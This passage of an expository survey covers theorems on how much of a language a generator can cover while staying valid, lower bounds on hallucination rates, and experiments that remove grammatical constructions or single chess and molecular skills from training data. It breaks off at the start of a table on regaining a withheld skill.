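### Guarantees of partial coverage

A generator that cannot produce every string in a language may still produce a good part of it. To measure how much, theorists rank the strings, for example by importance, and calculate the fraction of the first n that the generator eventually produces. The lower density is the lowest value that this fraction keeps coming close to as n grows. Among the positive integers, the powers of ten have a lower density of zero, and the even numbers one half.

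Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, proved that for every countable collection of languages, some generator eventually produces only valid strings and reaches a lower density of at least one half. Their earlier method guaranteed only one eighth.

No method can guarantee more than half of the language's strings, mainly because the generator and its opponent take turns, not because the generator doesn't know the language. The opponent can always show the highest-ranked string that neither has used, so it takes about half of them. Cai and colleagues point out that a generator that writes q strings per turn can guarantee q/(q + 1), which is 90 per cent for nine strings. They also show that a generator that chooses randomly can reach about 63 per cent on average if the opponent must fix the order of the examples in advance.

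Their method avoids the collapse to powers of ten by waiting a long time before it moves to a smaller language, and the required wait doubles with every change. If an example contradicts the smaller language, the method returns to the larger one. When the true language is B, it therefore spends long periods writing ordinary numbers. When the true language is N₃, it eventually moves to N₃, and no example ever forces it back. After an initial period, the opponent can use contradictions to take at most about 20 of the first million strings.

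This guarantee doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the two measure coverage differently. Lower density is measured over everything a generator writes in an endless run, during which it keeps changing its guess. The impossibility theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues is about what a generator could write at a single stage of training. A released model is closer to the second case, since its parameters are fixed and may have been fixed when its guess was narrow.

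Kleinberg and Wei also consider an opponent who shows only an infinite subset of the true language, chosen freely, which they compare to censored or selected training data. For every countable collection of languages, a generator can still reach a point after which it writes only valid strings. If the subset has lower density α in the true language, the generator can guarantee that its output has lower density at least α/2.

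Suppose the candidates are B and the narrow languages, the true language is B, and a filter passes only even numbers. Once 24 has appeared in the data, every remaining candidate contains all the numbers from 1 to 24, because a narrow language that stopped earlier would not contain 24. The generator can therefore output 7, which is certain to be valid, even though the filter removes every odd number. The filtered data have a density of one half, so the guaranteed density is one quarter.

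Now suppose that the filter passes only 1, 2 and the powers of ten, which are exactly the strings of N₂. A generator that is guaranteed to become valid when the true language is N₂ must eventually stop writing numbers outside N₂, including 7. In both cases the true language is the same and the filter removes 7, but the generator can recover 7 only when no candidate language matches the filtered data. For a real model, the outcome would depend on which patterns its architecture and training make it treat as plausible, which the theorems do not determine.

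A generator can also have high average coverage and still leave large gaps. If it covers every positive number except the k + 1 numbers starting at 2ᵏ, for every k, its lower density is 1, yet the gaps grow without limit. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) use a stricter measure, lower Banach density, which is calculated over every long stretch of the ranking, not just those that start at the beginning. They prove that for some countable collections, every generator that eventually writes only valid strings must leave arbitrarily long stretches of the true language almost uncovered.

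They study this because developers often represent texts as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. An empty region would then be a topic or style that the model hardly ever produces. The result concerns specially constructed collections, and the same paper describes a class for which the guarantee of one half holds in every long stretch. In a sequel, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) show that the best local guarantee can take any value from zero to one half, depending on the collection. When strings have two or more coordinates, a generator that does as well as possible for one target language may have to do worse for another.

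### Allowing some errors

If producing only valid strings reduces coverage, a generator might cover more by accepting a few errors. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) found a setting where this works. They count a string only if the generator writes it before a deadline, which is later for strings lower in the ranking. They prove that for some collections, any generator that eventually stops making errors has a lower density of zero, however late the deadlines are.

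The collection of B and the narrow languages is of this kind. The opponent shows only numbers from N₂ for a very long time. A generator that must become valid for N₂ eventually writes only powers of ten, and the deadlines for nearly all other numbers pass. The opponent then moves to N₃ and waits even longer. The true language is B, and the generator has missed almost all of it.

Ganju and colleagues show that a generator can avoid this by continuing to try numbers outside the narrow language, less and less often. If the narrow language is the true one, the generator makes infinitely many errors, but the share of errors falls towards zero. This restores a lower density of one half if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank. For example, if the string of rank i has a deadline of i² rounds, 1,000 deadlines have passed after a million rounds, so the generator must risk an error in at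 least roughly one round in a thousand.

Allowing more errors increases coverage only in some collections. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study uncountable collections, which are too large to fit on a numbered list. For any error rate above zero and any density up to one half, they construct a collection for which a generator can achieve both values. No generator for that collection can have a lower error rate, and none can have a higher density however many errors it makes. In another of their collections, a generator can become fully valid, but no amount of error raises its density above zero. For countable collections without deadlines, extra errors are unnecessary because a generator can reach the maximum density with finitely many errors.

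### Limits of the generation theorems

An impossibility theorem for a collection of languages means that no single generator works for every language in it. A generator may still do well on a particular language, such as the one people write. Kalavasis and colleagues know of no general test for whether a learner can identify the languages in a collection, unless the test can use a strong oracle, a source of answers that perhaps no program can compute. This makes it hard to tell whether a learner could identify the languages in a realistic collection.

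Most of the positive results also set no limit on how many examples the learner needs. Suppose there are only two candidate languages, all strings and all strings of even length. A learner can guess the even-length language until it sees a string of odd length, and this rule is always right eventually. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that no fixed number of examples is enough, because the opponent can hold back the first odd-length string for as long as it likes.

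Kalavasis and colleagues show that when examples are drawn at random, the probability that a generator is not yet valid falls exponentially with the number of examples. How quickly it falls depends on the distribution. If one crucial string has a probability of one in a billion, the chance of missing it also falls exponentially, but takes about 4.6 billion examples to reach 1 per cent.

These theorems are hard to apply to language models mainly because they are about which strings a generator can write, not how often it writes them. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from its full distribution can write any string. Under the theorems' definitions, such a model always has full coverage and is never valid. It fails validity to the same degree whether it gives an invalid string a probability of one in a trillion or one half. Top-k and top-p sampling exclude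 some strings, but a user would care far more about how common errors are than whether errors are possible.

### A generator as a classifier of valid text

A second line of theory measures the probability of errors directly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings (V) and errors (E). They assume that the training distribution contains only valid strings, and define the error rate as the probability that the model generates a string from E.

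They then use the model to classify strings. Its test consists half of valid strings drawn from the training distribution and half of errors picked uniformly at random from E. The classifier calls a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of this test that it gets wrong. The calibration gap compares two probabilities for the set of all strings that the classifier calls valid: how often the model writes a string from this set, and how often the training distribution produces one. The gap is the difference between them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

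error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − calibration gap.

The short proof uses the set A of strings that the classifier calls valid. Because the test is half valid strings and half errors, twice the misclassification rate equals the fraction of valid strings outside A plus the fraction of errors inside A.

- Each error inside A has a probability above 1/|E| under the model. If A contains k errors, the model gives them a combined probability of at least k/|E|. The share of errors inside A is therefore no larger than the probability that the model writes one of them.
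- The share of valid data outside A differs from the model's own probability outside A by exactly the calibration gap. That probability is made up of errors and valid strings. Each valid string outside A has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|.

Adding these up shows that twice the misclassification rate is at most the sum of the model's probability of errors inside A, its probability of errors outside A, |V|/|E|, and the calibration gap. The first two terms sum to the error rate, so rearranging gives the bound.

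A version of the theorem with prompts covers questions such as when someone's birthday is. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know". Suppose the classifier does only slightly better than chance.

| Term | Meaning for birthdays | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | Share of correct and wrong responses that the classifier confuses | 0.4 |
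| Ratio of valid responses to errors | 2 valid responses, 364 wrong dates | 0.0055 |
| Calibration gap | Difference between the model and the data in the probability of responses called valid | 0.02 |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 2 × 0.4 − 0.0055 − 0.02 | about 0.77 |

The model must therefore give a wrong date at least 77 per cent of the time. The bound is almost exact for a model that gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each date's probability of 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid and misclassifies half of the test. If the data never contain "I don't know", the calibration gap is zero and the bound is 99.5 per cent, compared with a true error rate of 99.7 per cent.

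The bound is useful only if the calibration gap is small, and likelihood training tends to make it small. Suppose the model generates strings from A more often than they appear in the training data. Scaling down all the probabilities in A by a common factor and scaling up the rest would then lower the cross-entropy. A model at a minimum of the training loss can't be improved this way, provided it is flexible enough to make the adjustment. Later training can widen the gap again. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

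Misclassification can also come from a weak model rather than missing information. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same prompt beginning with "He" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model cannot distinguish them and errs at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

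### Facts that appear only once

No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can only guess it. In 2024, Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on how often a calibrated model hallucinates facts of this kind. The bound depends on how many of these facts appear exactly once in the training data.

The bound relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating the probability of unseen events. Suppose that a random sample contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whom the sample mentions only once. Turing's method takes that share, 20 per cent, as the estimated probability that the next statement will be about someone new. A calibrated model gives about the right total probability to facts missing from its training data, but it can't distinguish the true ones from other possible statements, so most of that probability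 goes to false ones.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts and to models that may abstain. With at least 99 per cent probability, the error rate is no lower than the share of examples that are facts seen once, minus 2/364 for birthdays, minus the calibration gap, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which shrinks as the number of examples N grows. If 20 per cent of the examples are facts seen once and the calibration gap is zero, this lower bound is about 8 per cent for a million examples and 18 per cent for a hundred million. They also describe a calibrated method with an error rate of at most about 20 per cent for a hundred million examples, so the bound is close to the best possible.

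Cleaning the data doesn't remove these errors, because the proof already assumes that the training data contain no false statements. Deleting one person's wrong birthday doesn't supply another person's missing birthday. Mistakes in real data would probably lead to more errors, because the model may also repeat them.

Curation can still change the share of facts seen once, which changes the bound. A filter that kept only pages about famous people would reduce that share and lower the bound for questions drawn from the filtered data. But users would still ask about the people it removed, and the theorem gives no guarantee for them because it assumes that training and use involve the same mix of questions. Turing's estimate also requires independent draws. After deduplication, a fact may appear only once because its other copies were deleted, so the number of facts seen once no longer estimates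 how many are missing.

Negative examples play a different role in this bound than in the theorems about languages. In the collection of B and the narrow languages, a single label could rule out infinitely many candidates because the candidates had a structure. Birthdays have no such structure, so a label that someone was not born on 7 March rules out one of 364 wrong dates and gives no information about anyone else. The inequality also holds for any model, however it was trained, so negative examples can reduce the error rate only by changing a term on the right-hand side.

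A model can avoid errors by widening its calibration gap. For example, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" never gives a wrong date. If the training data always give a date, the classifier accepts only "I don't know" and rejects every correct date, so its misclassification rate is one half. The calibration gap is 1 because the model always writes a response that never appears in the data. The lower bound on the model's error rate is then slightly below zero, so it places no constraint on that rate.

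A model that only repeats its training examples escapes the bound in the same way. If 20 per cent of the distribution consists of facts it has not seen, its calibration gap is 0.2, which cancels the errors the bound would otherwise require. Kalai and colleagues also mention a more useful case, a system that looks up a fixed set of answers, does arithmetic with a calculator and abstains on everything else. Errors therefore result from matching the distribution of the data without knowing all the facts in it, and are not inevitable for every language system. Likelihood training pushes a model towards that match. On data that always give a date, for example, a model that always abstains would have an infinite loss.

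## Experiments that remove a grammatical construction

A language model might handle a construction that is missing from its training data by drawing on related sentences, because grammar has regular patterns. To test this, researchers delete every sentence that contains the construction, train a new model on the rest, and check how the model treats the construction.

### How the experiments work

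Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, applied the method to 15 kinds of construction. One is a subject that contains a prepositional phrase, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". The verb has to agree with "sketch", not with the nearer noun "lights". The filter removed all sentences with such a subject but left prepositional phrases in other positions, such as objects, and many simpler subjects that agree with their verbs. A model could combine these two patterns to handle the removed construction.

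The test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". The model is correct if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The pairs come from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs.

A released model may do well on such pairs only because it has seen many similar sentences. Removal experiments can support a causal claim because researchers train otherwise identical models on corpora that differ in a known way. Deleting sentences also makes a corpus smaller, which could lower scores by itself, so Patil and colleagues cut all their corpora to the same number of sentences. Other studies include a control corpus with the same amount of text deleted at random.

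Filters depend on software that labels the grammar of each sentence, and this software makes mistakes. Examples of the construction that remain in the data can make the comparison unreliable. Patil and colleagues therefore preferred filters that removed too much. These filters miss fewer examples, but they also delete some sentences that don't contain the construction and might have helped the model.

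### What models recover

Patil and colleagues used 3.05 million sentences from English Wikipedia, containing 83 million tokens. Each of their filters removed between 0.01 and 18.5 per cent of the sentences. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and LSTMs, an older type. The transformers had about 67 million parameters, and the LSTMs were roughly the same size. The paper illustrates the method with the filter for prepositional phrases, which removed the largest share of sentences. In this example, accuracy falls from 81.3 per cent with the full corpus to 74.2 per cent with the filtered one.

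Across the 15 filters, removing a construction had a small effect on both types of network. The transformers predicted ordinary text better than the LSTMs did, but they were no better at handling the removed constructions. A lower training loss therefore does not guarantee that a model will better handle constructions missing from its training data.

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied a more unusual construction, "a beautiful five days", which puts "a" before a plural noun and the adjective before the number. Their corpus, BabyLM, contains 100 million words, and only 2,448 of its 11.5 million utterances (about 0.02 per cent) include the construction. They trained 12-layer transformers on the corpus with and without these utterances. When they removed the utterances, they replaced them with more of the remaining text.

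The test was stricter than BLiMP's. The model had to prefer each acceptable phrase to four altered versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a five days", so guessing would score only 6.25 per cent. The scores also allowed for how common the individual words were. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70 per cent, and those that had seen no examples of the construction scored 47 per cent. Llama 2, a much larger model with 7 billion parameters, scored 83 per cent.

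Misra and Mahowald also replaced all the examples with a scrambled order, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this version scored 37 per cent on the scrambled order after seeing it more than two thousand times, whereas other models scored 47 per cent on the real construction without seeing it at all. In another test, replacing 300 of the real examples with scrambled ones made almost no difference to the scores, so a few hundred examples missed during removal are unlikely to explain the 47 per cent.

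### Which sentences make up for the missing ones

"A few days" also puts "a" before a plural noun, and "five miles is a long way" treats a plural quantity as a single thing. When Misra and Mahowald removed both the construction and phrases like these, the models gave the construction a 36.5 per cent lower probability on average. Removing more text at random had less effect. The related phrases mattered less when the corpus still included examples of the construction.

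Misra and Mahowald also tested the effect of variety by splitting the 2,448 utterances into two halves, one with a wide range of adjectives, numbers and nouns and the other with more repetition. Models trained on the varied half generally gave higher scores to new examples of the construction. A filter that reduces variety can therefore narrow what a model learns about a construction, even if it leaves many examples in place.

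Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might help. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for the helpful sentences without choosing a type in advance. They used the 15 constructions from the Wikipedia study, a transformer of the same size and about 2.4 million sentences. For each sentence, they calculated an influence score, which estimates how much the model's preference for acceptable sentences would change if that sentence had more weight in training. They set aside direct examples of the construction and deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences among the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus.

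New models trained without the influential indirect sentences did worse on all 15 constructions than models trained without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Five constructions had enough direct examples for the researchers to delete 60,000 of those instead, and this did less damage than deleting the indirect sentences.

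Many of the influential sentences shared part of the construction's structure. In one test, a model must choose between "themselves" and "itself" when a long clause separates the pronoun from the noun it refers to. One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which contains the pronoun but no such clause. Deleting the indirect evidence for one construction lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that construction but only 0.3 points on others.

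A model can score well on a test while depending on a small part of the corpus. Models trained on the full corpus scored 82 per cent on a test of words such as "ever" after "only". Removing the influential sentences from the corpus lowered accuracy by 42 points more than removing random sentences did.

Indirect evidence does not always help. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added sentences to a corpus instead of removing them. The added sentences contained invented words, with up to 100 sentences per word, and the corpus was 16 million words of Wikipedia text. They then trained BabyBERTa, a small model that fills in hidden words, on the combined text. When the added sentences included the correct test sentences, scores generally rose with repetition. Sentences with the same structure but different surrounding words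 helped in only about half of the seven tests, and sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

In one test, the model had to learn that an invented verb takes an object. The indirect examples had the form "every lion hunts what no prey can [verb]", where "what" is the object. Accuracy fell as the model saw more of these sentences. They all ended with the invented verb, so the model may have learned the verb's position instead of its relation to "what".

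The form of the invented words also affected the results. Oba and colleagues mostly used artificial labels that did not resemble English. With such labels, accuracy on agreement with "this" and "these" rose from 47 to 76 per cent after 25 indirect examples. When they used invented nouns that looked like English and took a plural "s", accuracy was already about 90 per cent without any examples. A model seems to infer a missing combination of familiar parts more easily than the grammar of a word whose form gives no clues to it.

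### Learning that a form is unacceptable

A model also needs to reject ungrammatical sentences. English speakers say "The meeting lasted an hour" but not "An hour was lasted by the meeting", although most verbs that take an object allow the passive. Training data with only positive examples never labels the second sentence as ungrammatical. Cara Su-Yi Leong and Tal Linzen studied this problem in *Language models can learn exceptions to syntactic rules* (2023), and in 2024 they used altered training data to study how models learn the passive.

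A learner could treat the missing passives as indirect negative evidence. Suppose that 10 per cent of the uses of a typical verb are passive. If "last" were typical, the probability of seeing it 100 times without a passive would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. For a verb that appears only five times, the probability would be 59 per cent, so the absence would be very weak evidence. The size principle relies on the same reasoning, by which a model should reject a missing form more firmly when it has had more opportunities to see it.

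Filtering can make an acceptable form as absent from the corpus as an unacceptable one. To test the passive, Patil and colleagues removed sentences with passives of the verbs in the test, such as "insulted", but kept passives of other verbs. They then tested whether the model preferred "Jeffrey's sons are insulted by Tina" to "Jeffrey's sons are smiled by Tina". Neither verb appeared in the passive in the filtered corpus, so the model could not choose by how often it had seen each verb's passive. The model could still learn from active sentences that "insult" takes an object and "smile" usually does not.

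People accept "a beautiful five days" but reject "a blue five pencils", because "blue" describes each pencil and not the group. Misra and Mahowald removed the whole construction from their training corpus, so it contained neither form. Their models still gave lower scores to adjectives like "blue" in this construction than to adjectives that people accept.

The removal still lowered accuracy on the acceptable form from 70 to 47 per cent. Part of the loss may reflect indirect negative evidence, and part may come from losing examples that would have raised the construction's probability. The experiment does not separate the two causes, but it shows that the models did not treat everything missing from the corpus as equally unacceptable.

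Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested several restrictions that children learn with little or no correction. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument holds that children hear too little evidence to work out such rules, so they must be born with a bias towards the right ones. Two of the tests concern forms that speakers avoid:

- In an island, a question word cannot refer to something inside a certain part of the sentence. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is acceptable, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
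- "Want to" cannot become "wanna" when the question is about who will perform the action. "Who do you want to laugh?" is acceptable, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

The researchers trained transformers on text similar to what children hear and read, including conversations, subtitles and simple stories. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the models scored the acceptable sentence higher. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

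| Restriction | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island: clause such as "after seeing Jack" | 73.5 | 85.6 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Island: clause beginning with "whether" | 93.7 | 86.7 | 83.7 | 84.9 |
| Island: noun with a relative clause | 37.4 | 43.7 | 41.6 | 65.4 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 |

Only the first row shows the steady rise expected from the prediction about missing forms. The second falls and then levels off. In the third, the models preferred the unacceptable sentence more than half the time until the corpus reached 100 million words. Larger corpora also contain more acceptable questions, so even the first row doesn't show that the absence of unacceptable sentences caused the improvement. The 10-million-word models were also smaller, with 29.6 million parameters instead of 110.6 million.

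A model can score well on the "wanna" test without a general rule about sentence structure. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the four before it, scored 77.4 per cent after 10 million words, almost the same as the transformer. Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored only 25.6 per cent, which means they tended to prefer the wrong sentence. This is probably because "wanna" hardly ever appears in Wikipedia, so choosing formal writing removed most of the evidence about how people use the word.

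### Removing direct evidence and comparing with children

Yang and colleagues also removed direct evidence for two rules. The first is that in yes/no questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?", the helping verb at the front must come from the main clause, even if another helping verb appears earlier in the corresponding statement. The second is that words such as "himself" and "herself" must refer to a noun in the correct part of the sentence. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", for example, "herself" refers to the girl.

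The filters removed questions whose subject contained a relative clause (about 0.22 per cent of the corpus) and sentences in which "himself" or a similar word followed at least two nouns or pronouns (about 0.067 per cent). The researchers then checked 1,000 remaining sentences for each rule. They found no missed questions and six missed reflexive sentences, from which they estimated that about 30 remained among 1.5 million sentences.

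| Rule | 10 million words, without direct evidence | 10 million, with | 50 million, without | 50 million, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 55.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 62.1 |

Restoring the removed sentences did not consistently help with either rule. For questions, the models stayed close to chance with or without the direct evidence, so the result doesn't show that they can learn the rule without it. For reflexives, the models improved with more text even when the direct evidence was missing, but mostly on one of the two parts of the test. When the training text without direct evidence grew from 10 to 50 million words, accuracy rose from 61.0 to 79.9 per cent on sentences like the one about the boy and the girl. On sentences like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where the nearest noun phrases are nested, it rose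 only from 44.6 to 50.3 per cent, which is about the level of guessing.

Children hear or read very roughly 10 to 50 million words by age five, although estimates vary widely. In earlier studies, their accuracy on questions rose from 38 per cent at about three or four to 80 per cent at about five. On reflexives, it rose from 57.5 per cent soon after they turned four to 89.4 per cent soon after they turned six. The transformers reached only 73.1 per cent on reflexives after 100 million words and were still close to chance on questions. However, on the first kind of island in the table, they scored 91.3 per cent after 50 million words, compared with 78 per cent for four-year-olds.

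These comparisons are only approximate. The children produced sentences or acted out their meanings, whereas the models were tested by comparing the probabilities they assigned. Models can also go through the same text many times, up to 20 in Misra and Mahowald's experiments. The results weaken the claim that learning these rules always requires an inborn knowledge of grammar, since some models learned part of them from limited text. They also suggest that children make better use of the evidence for several of the rules than the models do.

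Yang and colleagues gave the models biases that might help, such as attention patterns that follow the grammatical structure of a sentence. The version with these attention patterns did best on general grammar tests, but its advantage on the four poverty-of-the-stimulus tests was smaller and less consistent.

### From small grammatical studies to large corpora

The grammatical studies show that a model trained to maximize likelihood can still accept some forms that a filter removed from its data. Larger models can also recover missing forms in principle, but they may rely on different evidence. Dai and colleagues cite research in which training data affected small and large models similarly, and a study in which the texts that most influenced larger models shared less wording with the test.

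The amount and kind of text removed may matter more than the size of the model. Most of the grammar filters deleted a small share of sentences and kept closely related ones. The filters for Olmo 3 discarded about 85 per cent of web documents before deduplication. Removing whole documents can take away direct examples and the related material that would help a model recover them.

Sentence pairs also measure only part of coverage. A model that gives the acceptable sentence a probability of one in a trillion and the unacceptable sentence one in ten trillion passes the pair, but it would almost never write either. Misra and Mahowald tested the form of "a beautiful five days", not whether a model could interpret it or use it in a task. Grammar is also unusually easy to recover from the remaining data, because the same patterns recur across millions of sentences on unrelated subjects. If a corpus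 is filtered to exclude a subject, the remaining text may contain no such evidence for that subject's specialist facts.

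## Experiments that withhold one skill

Most of the experiments on grammar test a model once, at the end of training, so they do not show how the effect of a removal changes as the model improves, or how much data would reverse it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured both. They withheld single skills from models of chess, the board game Othello, molecules, nested brackets and web text. The largest chess model had 3 billion parameters, and the largest web-text models had 7 billion.

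### Hiding the answers but not the text

The chess experiments are the most detailed. The model reads the moves of a game, each as one token, and predicts the next one. A player whose king is under attack is in check and must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. This happens in about 7 per cent of positions.

Marosi and Antal withheld this skill using target thinning, which applies loss masking to a chosen share of the replies to check, so the model reads those replies but does not train on them. The share it still trains on is f, which ranges from 0 (none of the replies) to 1 (all of them).

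The researchers then measured the model's competence when the player is in check. They divided the probability the model gave to legal moves by the total probability it gave to legal moves and to moves that leave the king under attack.

Marosi and Antal compared models with the same background loss, which is the cross-entropy on held-out text outside the withheld skill. Two chess models with the same background loss, for example, predict ordinary moves equally well. Comparing models after the same amount of text could be misleading, because a larger model, or one trained for longer, is better at everything.

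In models with 9.7 million parameters, keeping a tenth of the replies delayed the skill. Competence reached 0.70 only after the background loss had fallen by a further 0.40 nats. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen moves caused no delay. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, the delay changed by at most 0.03 nats for each tenfold increase in size.

### A formula for the gap

Marosi and Antal derive the size of the gap from a simple assumption about what a model learns. They treat the model's prediction in each position as a weighted average of the replies to check in the training data, with weight f, and everything the model has learned from similar positions without a check, with weight τ, which they call corpus support.

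Replies to check in real games are always legal, so only the second source gives any probability to moves that leave the king under attack. Increasing f therefore adds weight to legal moves and none to unsafe ones. The odds of a legal move, meaning its probability divided by that of an unsafe one, rise in a straight line as f goes from 0 to 1. If τ is measured in units of what the full set of replies would add, the odds are proportional to f + τ. Compared with a model trained on all the replies, the logarithm of the odds changes by

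ln((f + τ)/(1 + τ)).

At f = 0, the fraction inside the logarithm is τ/(1 + τ). This equals the odds in a model trained on no replies divided by the odds in one trained on all of them, so the researchers could calculate τ from those two models. In chess, τ was about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats and 0.015 at 1.85 nats.

Suppose f = 0.1. With τ = 0.15, the fraction is 0.25/1.15, or 0.22, and its logarithm is −1.53. With τ = 0.015, the fraction is 0.115/1.015, or 0.11, and its logarithm is −2.18. The gap is therefore wider for the better model.

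| Share of replies kept (f) | Loss in log odds, τ = 0.15 | Loss in log odds, τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 2.18 |
| 0 | 2.04 | 4.21 |

The gap can grow without limit only if a model keeps none of the replies. If it keeps some, the formula approaches ln f as τ approaches zero, which is a loss of 2.30 for f = 0.1.

These figures apply to a single position. The competence score pools all the test positions, including some where the model is nearly certain and a change in the odds hardly alters the probabilities. In chess, pooling multiplies the loss by 0.55 to 0.67, so for f = 0.1 the gap in the pooled score would be about 0.8 to 1.0 with the larger τ and 1.2 to 1.5 with the smaller τ.

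The gap widens because the model trained without the replies improves more slowly than the model trained on all of them. As background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, the pooled odds of a legal move grew about 1.5-fold for the first model and fivefold for the second.

### Where the formula worked

To test the formula, Marosi and Antal calculated τ from the models at f = 0 and f = 1 and then predicted the results for models in between, without fitting any parameter to those results. The typical error in log odds was 0.039 for 15 chess models with 9.7 million parameters and 0.089 for four models with 64 million.

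They also tested models with 7 billion parameters that had trained on only 30 per cent of the tokens naming a country's capital. The error in the predicted loss was 0.14, less than half the difference between two training runs with different random starts. When they left out corpus support, so that the predicted loss was just ln f, the error rose to 0.61.

The formula did worse on six other skills. Its errors were between 0.26 and 0.80 for five skills in Othello, molecules and web text. For matching brackets, the error was 1.7, so the predicted odds were wrong by a factor of more than five. Fitting the parameters to the thinned models reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42, but the results were then no longer predictions.

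Even in chess, its success does not confirm every step of the derivation. The derivation concerns single positions, so giving each position its own τ should have improved the predictions, but it made them worse, with errors of 0.20 and 0.32 for the two model sizes.

Measurements on small models predicted the delay in large ones. In chess, measurements on models with up to 431 million parameters predicted the effect of thinning in models with 1.28 billion and 3 billion. In web text, measurements on models with up to 1 billion parameters predicted the delay of six skills at 7 billion, with an average error of 0.058 nats.

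### What the model does when the king is in check

Marosi and Antal studied a chess model with 64 million parameters that had never trained on a reply to check. In 8,313 held-out positions with a check, it put 48 per cent of its probability on moves that would have been legal only if there were no check, such as bringing out a bishop while the king is under attack. A model trained on all the replies put 2 per cent on such moves. General progress did not correct this error, as the share stayed between 46 and 50 per cent at every background loss below 2.2 nats.

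The same model was much better at choosing among the legal replies. In positions with at least two legal replies, it gave the player's move the highest probability of any legal reply 64 per cent of the time. The model trained on all the replies did so 68 per cent of the time, and a random choice would have matched the player's move 30 per cent of the time.

This model's context had still included replies to check. The researchers therefore trained other models only on games in which no check occurs, about 9 per cent of the collection, and tested them on the first check of held-out games. These models' most probable legal reply matched the player's in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on all the replies. Ranking moves by how common they are in the training games would have matched the player's reply in about 41 per cent.

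A second test checked whether the models were responding to the position. It used pairs of boards on which the same piece has the same two moves. On one board the first move ends the check and the second leaves the king under attack, and on the other board this is reversed. A ranking that ignored the board would never be right on both. The models trained on games without a check preferred the legal move on both boards in 65 per cent of pairs at 9.7 million parameters and 78 per cent at 163 million. Models trained on all the replies did so in 93 to 97 per cent of pairs.

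Part of this ability came from related positions. A player may not expose the king to attack even when it is not in check, so ordinary games contain evidence about which moves are safe. When training ignored the positions where a move could expose the king in this way, the estimated corpus support fell by 63 per cent. Ignoring random groups of positions lowered it by 33 or 19 per cent, close to the share of positions ignored. The related positions played a similar role to phrases like "a few days" in the grammatical experiments.

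The molecular models had much less to learn from. They trained on SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters and marks a ring by putting the same digit after two atoms. For example, C1CCCCC1 is a ring of six carbon atoms. Marosi and Antal withheld the loss on the digit that closes a ring. Where a ring should have closed, a model with 9.7 million parameters gave the correct digit a probability of 0.04 per cent. It gave 74 per cent to another atom and 23 per cent to starting a branch.

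Training had not lowered the digit's score at those points, because the loss excluded them. The model had applied what it learned elsewhere in the strings, where an atom or a branch usually comes next. Chess may differ because a legal reply to check is also an ordinary move in many other positions, whereas the rest of the molecular data never trains a model to repeat an earlier digit.

Examples of one kind of excluded case may not help with another. The researchers further trained the smallest model trained on chess games without a check, using 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player can never block. The probability of a legal move rose from 57 to 90 per cent at other knight checks, but fell from 39 to 35 per cent where blocking was the only legal reply. Training on ordinary moves instead had the same effect on blocking, while training on examples of blocking raised that probability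 to 89 per cent.

### The cost of regaining the skill

Marosi and Antal next restored the loss on all replies to check, then continued training until the model assigned 60 per cent of the probability to legal moves. They compared the number of tokens this took with the number a new model of the same size needed from the start. The table gives the results for two model sizes at three stages of training.

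| Parameters | Tokens read before the replies returned | Background loss | Tokens needed, compared with a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
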